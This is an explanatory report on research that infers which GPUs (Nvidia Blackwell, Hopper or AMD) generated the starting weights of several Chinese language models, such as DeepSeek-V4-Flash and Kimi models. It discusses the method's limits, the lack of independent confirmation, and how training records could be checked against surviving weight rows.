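In the clearest result, DePue ran unmodified PyTorch on a Blackwell B300 and reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weights bit for bit. Of the other 24 rows, 16 were highly correlated with the generated values and training had partly changed eight, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian news report. A Hopper H100 reproduced none of the preserved rows. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. Changing the seed by one eliminated the matches.

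DePue also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026) reports that the method gave the right answer for all 24.

One alternative explanation is an AMD MI300X chip with only 148 or 152 of its 304 units switched on. DePue tried this on a real MI300X and got the same layouts. But AMD and NVIDIA chips calculate some starting values slightly differently. Of the 377 preserved V4-Flash values that could distinguish the two, 363 matched NVIDIA and none matched AMD. He couldn't make this distinction for the other five models, but he considers AMD unlikely because a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in this odd way.

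These matches are strong evidence about the hardware that generated V4-Flash's starting weights, but much weaker evidence about the hardware that trained it, because a developer can generate the weights on one machine and copy them to another. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the report as saying that the fingerprint "supports, without proving, the inference" of training on Blackwell. Financial Express goes further, stating that the models "were trained" on those chips. The matches also don't show where the chips were, who owned them, or whether anyone broke export law.

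A later model can also inherit the traces. Moonshot AI developed Kimi K3.1-Pro by further training Kimi K3, so the six models didn't come from six independent runs. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, combines Hopper-era weights with a small part that matches Blackwell.

DePue's results still need independent confirmation. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked the findings, but he didn't name them. By 14 November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs. The Vanguard found no comment from the four developers in the sources it reviewed.

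Separate evidence suggests that traces of the starting weights can survive training. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that untrained language models already have small, seed-dependent biases in their predictions, and used these biases to identify models after training. Their method recognizes a model's origin but doesn't identify chips.

A verifier with a training record could also test the surviving weights, which takes little compute. If the trainer discloses a seed, the untouched rows in the final model should match the starting weights generated from that seed. A glued record would fail if the second run had a different seed. However, a dishonest trainer who knows about the test can overwrite those rows, usually without affecting the model, since it never uses them. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* cites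 a US official who expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips before a release. DePue found no such trace in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which could mean that somebody removed it or that the developer generated the starting weights in another way.

Training that is reproducible across hardware would also remove this evidence. OPEN-1B's random number generator gives the same starting weights on every supported chip, so its untouched rows could reveal the seed but not the GPU. If an H100, a laptop and an ordinary processor all produce the recorded bits, a matching replay also can't show which of them did the original training. An inspector who needs to know that would have to examine the chips or their logs.
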